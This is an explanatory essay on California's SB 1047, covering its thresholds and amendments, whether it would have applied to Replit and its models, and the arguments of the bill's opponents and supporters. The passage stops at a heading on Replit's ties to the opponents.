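# Replit, Amjad Masad and California's SB 1047

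## What would SB 1047 have required, and would it have covered Replit?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many opponents argued on behalf of startups and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Replit, a company led by Amjad Masad that sells tools for writing software, had an interest in both. It trained and released its own small models and relied on other companies for large ones.

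Replit began in 2016 with a cloud development environment, a website where people write and run code without installing anything. In 2024 it launched Replit Agent, which builds working applications from a plain-English description, and then reorganised its business around that product, according to Temporal, one of its software suppliers. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, says in Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* that customers paid $25 for access. The agent used Anthropic's Claude models rather than a model of Replit's own. Anthropic says Replit chose Claude in 2024, and Replit ran the models on Vertex AI, the Google service that hosts them.

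Replit also trained its own language models. In a post about its methods, it said that most companies were "completely reliant on only a handful of large tech firms" for such models. The programmer Simon Willison noted Replit's first open release in *replit-code-v1-3b*. That model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a successor had 3.3 billion. In April 2024, Madhav Singhal (2024) presented another model, for repairing bugs. According to ZenML's *Building Production-Ready LLMs for Automated Code Repair* (2024), Replit made this 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-v1.5, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bill could therefore have affected Replit as a trainer, a fine-tuner or a customer, and its terms differed for each.

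### What the final bill required

Nearly all the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

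A model could also have become covered through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to adapt it to a task. This applied only if the original model was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds except to adjust them for inflation, so covering a model that cost $5 million to train would have required a new law.

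The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model carried out with limited human oversight. The definition covered other comparably serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

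Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out the developer's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

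Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

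Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The bill listed factors for judging whether a developer had met this standard, including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a good protocol would have helped a developer's defence but not guaranteed its success.

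Open-source developers had feared that nobody could comply with the shutdown duty after publishing a model's weights. The final text applied the duty only to training runs and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies on other people's machines.

Once a model was in use, the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who told the authorities that the company was breaking these rules. The same protection applied to warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered.

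The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. Fines would have been available only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction or damages, including punitive damages.

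The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener said would let startups and researchers take part in large-scale AI. The bill itself would have created only a 14-member consortium, which would draft a framework for the cluster by January 2026 and make "reasonable efforts" to place it in the University of California. The consortium would also have depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

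### How the text changed

SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. At that stage it was broader than the final version in one important respect: it covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost, and any model that a developer could expect to perform about as well.

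Wiener's amendments of 5 June removed the performance clause and added the $100 million condition, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and wrote *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as thezvi, thought this a severe loss. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations each year, so the real threshold would rise above 10^26. Under the same amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original took over responsibility for the result.

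Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote much of the bill and explained why in *SB 1047* (2024). The committee removed the "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most duties by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. Developers had to make that judgement before training, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and made outside audits compulsory.

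That round changed the bill's definition of a developer, which bears directly on companies like Replit. The earlier text defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but exempted several groups by name, including application developers using models made by others. The committee saw loopholes in the list of exemptions, so it deleted the list and adopted a definition based on who trained the model. Under the new definition, application companies no longer needed an exemption.

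The last large revision followed the Assembly Appropriations Committee's vote on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. They also dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its work to the Government Operations Agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. After one more set of amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

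### Replit's models against the thresholds

Replit's largest openly released code model is Replit Code V-1.5 3B, which the company put out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to the model card that Replit published, it has 3.3 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. (The data came to about 200 billion tokens, which the model went through five times. Repeats count here, because each pass costs computing.)

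A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. That gives:

6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, about 5,000 times the estimate for Replit's training run. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of two or three, the run would still be far below the threshold. Replit used 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a fairly ordinary assumption, the run would have taken four or five days, and the same machines would have needed about 62 years to reach 10^26. The run was also far below the bill's cost threshold. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, it would have cost less than $70,000.

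The bug-repair model was a fine-tune of a base model that cannot have been covered by the bill. By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 2,400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while the leaked figure for GPT-4, which the Assembly committee cited with some caution, was 13 trillion. Fine-tuning a model that was not covered created no duties under the bill, however much the fine-tuner spent.

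The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model. The rule covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The 128 chips that trained Replit's model had less than a hundredth of that capacity, and they were part of a training platform run by another company, MosaicML. Using Claude through Google's cloud would not have made Replit a developer under the bill, since Replit did not train Claude.

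On these facts, Replit would have had no duties under SB 1047, so it would not have had to write a protocol, hire an auditor or sign a statement. Growth in revenue or users alone would not have changed that, because the thresholds were based on spending on a single training run.

### Exposure through other companies' models

A law can affect a company it places no duties on by making something the company depends on scarcer or more expensive. Replit depended on other developers' models, and open-weight models raised a different problem from hosted ones.

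Suppose a developer had released a covered model with open weights, and a small company had fine-tuned it for $200,000. Calvin writes that under the August text, anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a developer "and thus has no obligations". Responsibility under the bill would have stayed with the original developer. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reads the bill the same way. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter and determined critic of the bill, also read it this way in *SB 1047 is Amended*, and objected that developers would have to take reasonable care over fine-tunes made by other people. The small company would still have been responsible for its own conduct under ordinary law, which the bill left in place.

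The enrolled bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tunes that use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $200,000 fine-tune is neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and it would probably have mattered little, because the original developer's protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for modifications made after training, including fine-tuning.

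This arrangement suited the fine-tuner and put the risk on whoever released the weights. The Assembly committee had doubts about it in June, when the fine-tuning threshold was already 3 × 10^25 operations, close to a third of the minimum for a covered model. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 13 trillion used in the original training. It wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of later changes. The August amendments softened the duty to reasonable care but left it with the original developer. A developer who found the risk too great could keep its weights private, which would have left companies that build on open weights with fewer to choose from. One of the main disputes over the bill was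 how likely this was.

SB 1047 could have affected the price and availability of hosted models. Anthropic would have had to meet all the bill's duties for any Claude model that crossed the thresholds, and it could have passed the expense on to customers or delayed a release. It would also have needed the ability to shut the model down, and a shutdown would have disabled any product built on it. In June 2024 the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing that the bill required for coverage, so these effects would have begun with later generations.

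The final text favoured customers in two ways. It voided contract clauses that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto the people who used its products. The August amendments also deleted a requirement that developers selling access to covered models publish a uniform price schedule, a rule that both startups and larger companies had complained about, so a large buyer of Claude such as Replit could keep negotiating its own price.

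## What did Masad and Replit say about the bill?

No statement on SB 1047 by Masad or Replit has come to light, whether for the bill, against it or about the veto, although the company had an indirect interest in it through the models it bought and adapted. Masad may have commented in an old post on X or a podcast that could still turn up, and a private call to a legislator's office would leave no public trace. So far, there is no basis for calling either of them an opponent of the bill, or for saying that they campaigned against it.

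Signatures are the next best evidence. Opponents of the bill circulated at least two public letters, and the legislature listed organisations that had registered a position.

### The letters and the legislature's list

The *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill has 228 numbered signatures. They do not include those of Masad, his Replit co-founders Haya Odeh and Faris Masad, or the company's president, Michele Catasta. No signatory listed Replit as an employer.

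Anyone could add a name to the list through a web form, and at least four people appear twice. Some signatories gave their employer as "N/A", "Stealth Startup" or "Large corporation", so a Replit engineer could have signed without naming the company. The list is dated 16 September 2023, which must be a mistake for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023. If the month and day are right, anyone who signed in the 13 days before the veto would be missing.

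Even a perfect list of signatories would be weak evidence about people who were not on it, because most founders who disliked the bill probably never signed anything. If one in twenty of them signed this letter, someone who started at a 50% chance that Masad opposed the bill should lower it only to about 49% after finding his name missing. The letter did reach other makers of coding tools, since Sourcegraph's chief technology officer signed it. That might justify a slightly larger adjustment, but not a confident conclusion.

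The other letter came from Y Combinator, the startup investor whose programme Replit went through in 2018. It is unclear whether anyone from Replit signed it. Dustin Gardiner and Lara Korte's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), which broke the news on 21 June, reported that more than 140 AI startup founders had signed. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) later put the number at more than 130. Neither report listed the signatories.

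A Replit signature on that letter would be evidence of opposition to the June text, which was not the text Newsom vetoed. According to Y Combinator, the letter came together in less than 48 hours. The Assembly's privacy committee had approved a heavily amended bill on 18 June, and FastDemocracy dates the new text to 20 June, so founders were signing while the bill was changing. One of their complaints was about the perjury penalty, which the August amendments removed. A founder who signed in June could have been content with the bill by September or could have disliked both versions. The *Open Letter* is better evidence of opposition to the final text, because its signatories asked Newsom to reject it.

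Sources also differ on whether the signatories were companies or founders. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that "a host of AI start-ups" had signed, whereas Gardiner and Korte described the signatories as founders. The difference may be slight at a small company, where the founder who runs the business usually decides its politics too. It matters more at larger companies. The *Open Letter*'s signatories include employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, and nobody would take an engineer's signature as the employer's position. If Masad had signed as Replit's chief executive, reporters could fairly have written that Replit's chief executive opposed the bill, but a claim that Replit opposed it would have needed a statement from the company.

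The legislature's lists come closer to that, because they record organisations. Replit is not listed as a supporter or opponent in the list that the California State Assembly privacy committee published for its hearing on 18 June. It has 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two groups that would support the bill if amended and two that would oppose it unless amended.

Replit's absence from the list of opponents is very weak evidence of its position, because the list also omits the bill's best-known corporate critics. Y Combinator isn't on it, though it came out against the bill three days after the hearing. Google, Meta and Microsoft aren't on it either, though The Markup reported in August that all three had sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill. Almost all the listed opponents were trade or business associations, some with little connection to AI, such as the California Land Title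 Association, and none was an AI startup.

The committee's list of supporters is a little more informative. It includes several small AI companies, among them Elicit, which makes a research assistant, so startups did register. A coalition of labs and startups had also written to the committee in favour of the bill. Replit is not on the list, which is weak evidence that it had not joined the organised support by mid-June. Its absence doesn't show whether it opposed the bill or was indifferent, and indifference would have been understandable because the bill placed no duties on the company.

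An organisation that took a position in July or August would also be missing from the June list. It could appear only in later legislative analyses of the bill, and FastDemocracy links to a dozen others, dated from March to October. Membership of a trade association would not establish a company's position either, since associations often take positions that some of their members do not share.

### Masad's wider views

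Masad's best-documented ambition is a world with a billion software creators. *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, describes this as a dream he has pursued for more than a decade. The full title includes the question of whether this would be "A Better End State than AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. In this view, large language models matter because they let people without training build programs.

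That goal is compatible with either position on SB 1047. Someone who holds it has reason to want capable models to be cheap and widely available, and might have worried that the bill could make developers more cautious about releasing them. But the same person might have thought that a bill aimed at $100 million training runs would not affect a billion amateur programmers, or that a catastrophe caused by AI would restrict access more than any statute would.

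Masad has also praised open-source software. An essay on his website is titled *Github and Open-source Is a Boon for the Underprivileged*; GitHub is a site where programmers share and work on code. Replit has complained about reliance on a few large firms and has made open releases of its own. All this gives reason to expect sympathy with the bill's open-source critics, but it is not evidence that Masad shared their reading of the bill, which depended on how its rules would affect developers far larger than Replit.

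It is unconfirmed whether Masad signed the late-2023 letter to President Biden about open-source AI. His signature would be more direct evidence of his views on regulation, but the letter predates SB 1047 by months, so it could show only his views on regulating open models in general.

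## Would the bill have harmed open models and startups?

There is nothing on record from Masad, so the arguments against SB 1047 here come from others, mostly investors, AI researchers and companies that publish open-weight models. Much of what they wrote concerned drafts that the legislature later changed. In the fullest written exchange, Senator Wiener answered Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July 2024, and a16z (2024) replied on 2 August, two weeks before the last large round of amendments.

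### Open weights

Critics said the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with a model after its weights were published and the developer had lost control of them. When Wiener introduced the bill in February, Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* predicted that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng criticized a later draft, from before August, for requiring developers to protect a model against misuse and unsafe modification, even by sophisticated attackers. Ng wrote that leading researchers disagree about what would count as adequate protection, so a developer could not know whether it had complied. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), who was a partner at a16z, compared the bill to holding carmakers liable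 for every accident in a car that its driver had modified.

The carmaker comparison goes too far. Lessig (2024), a Harvard law professor, answered a similar claim by members of Congress in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. Writing about the near-final text, he pointed out that someone else's misuse would not by itself have made a developer liable. The developer's liability would have come from failing to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

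Critics had a better case on the shutdown duty, at least until the final text. Wiener said in July that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control. a16z replied that the July text put that limit on modified versions but not on the original model, and the final text extended it to both. When the bill was already on Newsom's desk, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley still cited the "off switch" as a problem for open releases in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, though that complaint was out of date by then. His other objection, that nobody can track what people do to published code, still applied.

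*California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024) gives the best account of what remained. Brooks, then head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, wrote on 23 August and treated the shutdown problem as belonging to earlier drafts. He objected that a developer would have to "guarantee" that a model could not cause $500 million in losses even after bad actors had spent $10 million modifying it. "Guarantee" is wrong, since the standard by then was reasonable care. But the $10 million figure is a serious objection, because it would have paid for the training run behind Replit's largest open code model more than 140 times over, on the cost estimate given earlier, and safeguards that survive that much retraining are hard to imagine. Brooks also objected to a duty to make a model's actions traceable to it, which he likened to asking a paper company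 to monitor what its customers print. The final text also required only reasonable care here, so a developer with no practical means of tracing would have had a defence, though not a certain one.

This would have cost a startup money only if several things happened in turn. A developer would have had to train an open model large enough for the bill to cover, doubt that its safeguards would look reasonable once strangers had altered the model, and decide to keep the weights private. The startups that would have built on the model would then have had to lack an alternative nearly as good, leaving them to pay for a hosted model or do without. Reason argued briefly that developers would keep models closed "rather than risk getting sued" and that startups would suffer.

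The doubt about safeguards is believable, and the Assembly's privacy committee shared it. The decision to withhold is harder to judge. A developer whose tests showed a model to be harmless would have had little to fear from publishing it. If the tests showed that the model could help someone kill thousands of people, the bill was meant to prevent its release. The bill would mainly have deterred developers from publishing models whose danger was unclear, and nobody knows how many such models there would have been.

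The last step is the weakest, because a startup denied one open model loses only the difference between that model and the next best one it can get. Later evidence suggests that difference would have been modest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, combines benchmark results into a single capability score. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2, and Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, scores 147.4. The margins of error overlap almost completely, but by Epoch's estimates Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing to train. Grok 4 came out six months earlier, and the estimate of its training computing is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Startups could therefore have had very good open models trained with far less computing than the bill's threshold.

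Lessig went further and argued that the bill would have helped open models. He reasoned that a company building on an unreasonably dangerous model can itself be sued, so it should prefer a model with a circuit breaker. The argument is ingenious, but it fits hosted models better than open ones. As Lessig says in the same article, the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, so the bill would not have given a circuit breaker to a startup running downloaded weights. The startup would still have benefited from using a model tested for catastrophic misuse, which is worth something to a cautious buyer, though probably less than Lessig suggests.

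### Startups

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the $100 million condition meant the bill did not cover startups at all. a16z answered that training costs at early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed this threshold". As evidence, it said that many such companies, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million, which is different from spending that much on computing for one model.

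a16z also argued that the operation threshold was already catching up with the industry, since three existing models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations and none had done so 16 months before. But that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the relevant figure was 10^26, and none of them reached it. Another a16z claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, did not survive August, when the $10 million floor for fine-tuning went in.

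Midha had a different reason to expect the bill to cover many more developers over time. As algorithms improve, he said, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations will match today's 10^26 models. That prediction has come true, as the Kimi and Grok scores show, but it doesn't follow that the bill would have covered more developers. If developers can reach a given capability with less computing, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Midha's argument would have worked against the original bill's performance clause, but Wiener had removed that clause two weeks before a16z published the interview.

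Growth in training runs could have brought smaller companies under the bill, and a16z cited a rate of 4.1 times a year. The $100 million condition would have slowed this as computing got cheaper. In August, a16z complained that a new regulator could change the thresholds with no check on its discretion. The final text dropped that regulator and left the dollar figures to the legislature.

The argument over perjury was the most heated and the easiest to settle. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just a wrong prediction. a16z conceded that he was "generally correct" about the law, but objected that officers would still have to swear to the likely size of harms nobody could measure. It added that their lawyers would tell them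 to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. That criticism is sensible and doesn't depend on anyone going to prison. The August amendments settled the matter by removing the penalty.

Those amendments did less to reduce legal uncertainty. The July text required "reasonable assurance", which it defined mainly by saying it did not mean certainty. The amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", a standard courts have far more experience with. But Ng had worried that a jury might decide years later, with hindsight, that a developer's precautions had been unreasonable, and that could still happen under the new wording. Wiener answered that every developer already faces this risk, because anyone harmed by a model can sue under existing law. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic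 loss. This reply is weak for critical harms, since the victims of a chemical attack would have suffered more than economic loss and would not have signed a contract with the developer.

Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties *and* a catastrophe had followed. The July text allowed suits in more cases, and even the final text did not require a catastrophe.

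On compliance costs, a16z was right that large firms have lawyers on staff and startups must hire them. The startups facing this cost would have been those spending over $100 million on one training run. Legislators later made some allowance for such companies, which have large computing budgets and little income. In 2025, the California State Assembly privacy committee added a $100 million annual revenue test to the bill that became SB 53.

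Critics also predicted that companies would leave. Y Combinator saw "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", and Midha thought most startups would have to leave. Wiener replied that the bill, like California's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. To avoid the bill, a company would have to stop serving customers in California.

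a16z's rejoinder on this point pulls in two directions. It argued that the text required no connection to California at all and so reached unconstitutionally far. It also argued that developers could avoid the bill by moving away. Both could be true only if a court had cut the law back to conduct inside the state, and offering a model to Californians would probably still have counted. Its evidence of flight was that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, before the bill existed. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of regulation there. That example points to a different harm from relocation, and one Wiener's reply doesn't address: a developer might stay where it is and keep its best model out of California, where startups would miss it.

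### Rules for uses instead of models

Some opponents rejected the bill's whole approach, not just its drafting. Ng called it a fundamental mistake to regulate "AI technology instead of AI applications". Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". On this view, a model is a general tool, like a database, and the person who chooses to do harm with it should bear the blame. a16z added that federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

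Criminal law is a limited safeguard because it mostly applies after the event, and to people who can be found. This limit matters more for an attack that kills thousands than for fraud. It also matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because nobody can recall a published model, and the developer's last chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Lessig asked which other industry may sell a product that creates unreasonable risks of disaster without facing either regulation or liability. Wiener complained that neither investment firm had offered another way to reduce the catastrophic risk. That was a little unfair to Midha, who had called for more spending on defensive AI and stronger enforcement, but it fairly described much of the opposition. Ng's proposals included standard watermarks for AI-generated content and a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Neither would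 have done anything about biological weapons, although he also wanted more safety research.

The dispute rests on a disagreement about facts. Midha described the safety concerns behind the bill as "largely science fiction and theoretical". Anyone who believes that has no reason to regulate models, however well drafted the rules are. But prosecuting the user won't seem like enough to someone who thinks a model might give real help to a mass murderer.

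Rules about how AI models are used would fall largely on startups, because most of them use other companies' models. SB 1047 placed its duties on whoever did the expensive training, so a strict law on applications could easily have burdened a maker of coding tools such as Replit more than SB 1047 would have.

### How many models have passed the threshold

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train some well-known models. Comparing them with the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations helps check the prediction that the bill would soon cover startups and open models.

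| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Weights at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Closed |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Closed |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Open |
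| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Open |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, five months after Newsom's veto. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list adds Claude Opus 4, but gives it a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may have fallen short. Grok 4 brings the total to three at most, and in 2026 Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run.

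The true number is almost certainly higher, because leading developers rarely disclose how much computing they use and Epoch has no estimate for most of the flagship models of 2026. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. Progress towards that was uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the long first stage of training. OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models with less computing. The article predicted that larger runs would resume as new data centres opened.

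*What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024), which opposed the bill, argued that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models. For the first year or so after the veto, that was closer to the truth than a16z's warning. None of the models known to have met the bill's threshold came from a small company. A young company could meet it, as xAI did with Grok-3 when it was less than two years old, but xAI had raised billions of dollars.

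No open-weight model with a published estimate has come close to the 10^26 threshold. The largest in the table is Llama 3.1-405B, at 38% of the threshold, which was released before the legislature passed the bill. Two releases from 2026 suggest that this margin may be shrinking. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release so far, uses 104 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10^26.

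Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in November 2026, is a more telling case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. But Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, which is probably generous for this kind of work, that stage adds:

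10,500 × (2.4 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

The total is a little over a quarter of the bill's compute threshold. At an assumed $6 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning would have cost about $42 million, so Beam would have been outside the bill on both compute and cost, though not by much. An open-weight startup that trained at a few times that scale would be a covered developer, as a16z had warned, though some years later than it expected.

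Reflection also tested Beam for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and brought in outside evaluators before release. SB 1047 would have required similar work. The testing did not stop Reflection from publishing the weights, but the company had no legal duty of care over what other people might turn Beam into, and that duty was the part of the bill that worried Brooks.

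## Who organised against the bill, and what followed the veto?

Investors organised much of the opposition, and the two most prominent firms, Y Combinator and a16z, both had stakes in Replit. Y Combinator contributed the June letter, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists the signatories' four complaints. They objected to making developers liable for other people's misuse and expected fixed thresholds to become arbitrary as the technology changed. They also thought that the shutdown duty could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" and that the wording was so vague it would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like".

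a16z put up a website against the bill, according to From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed it. In his July *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener complained that the two firms had also used letters, podcasts and social media posts to reach founders and the public. Many founders probably heard about the bill from their investors before they read any of it, so the startup signatures are not wholly independent of the investors' campaign.

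The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body, also wrote letters opposing the bill. In August, NVCA (2024) pointed out that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is about $38 million each, for all purposes, over more than four years. A few very large companies pull the average up, so the typical startup in this group could not have paid for one $100 million training run. On 12 September, the association sent Newsom its *Request for Veto* (2024).

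The bill's other opponents included the AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and university labs, which published a statement, and Google, Meta and Microsoft, which wrote to lawmakers. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move on a state bill according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Other critics included Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Fortune, 2024).

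LeCun also signed the September *Open Letter*, giving New York University as his employer. Three Berkeley professors head its list of 228 signatories. Some organisations supplied several signatories, including seven from the image-model company Black Forest Labs, five from the think tank Abundance Institute, and three from a16z and its crypto arm.

Some signatories left messages for Newsom, a few of them more informative than the letter itself. The founder of Nous Research, which develops open models, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. This is better evidence of relocation than a16z's job figures, though it comes from one company with a reason to sound alarmed. The chief executive of FastCatalog.ai said the company relied on open models for reasoning tasks and would prefer rules for "specific deployment circumstances". FastCatalog.ai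 was in a similar position to Replit, since both built products on other developers' models.

### The bill's supporters

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported it. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

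Some support came from people who had worked at AI labs. The Markup interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction and that the people building it are best placed to guard against this. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger whistleblower protections. SB 1047 offered such protections, which had little to do with the dispute over startups and open models.

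Opponents questioned the supporters' motives. Fortune noted that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, had paid for work at the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them worry about human extinction. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of such supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Several people who signed the veto letter called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that powerful companies were using the law to shut out competitors. But Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with that charge.

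Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming bipartisan support for the bill, and that tech workers favoured it even more than the public did. The Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gives the opposite impression of the tech industry. Both can be true, because employees and investors need not agree. But few people polled would have known the bill's terms, so the results must have depended heavily on how pollsters described it.

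### Replit's ties to the opponents

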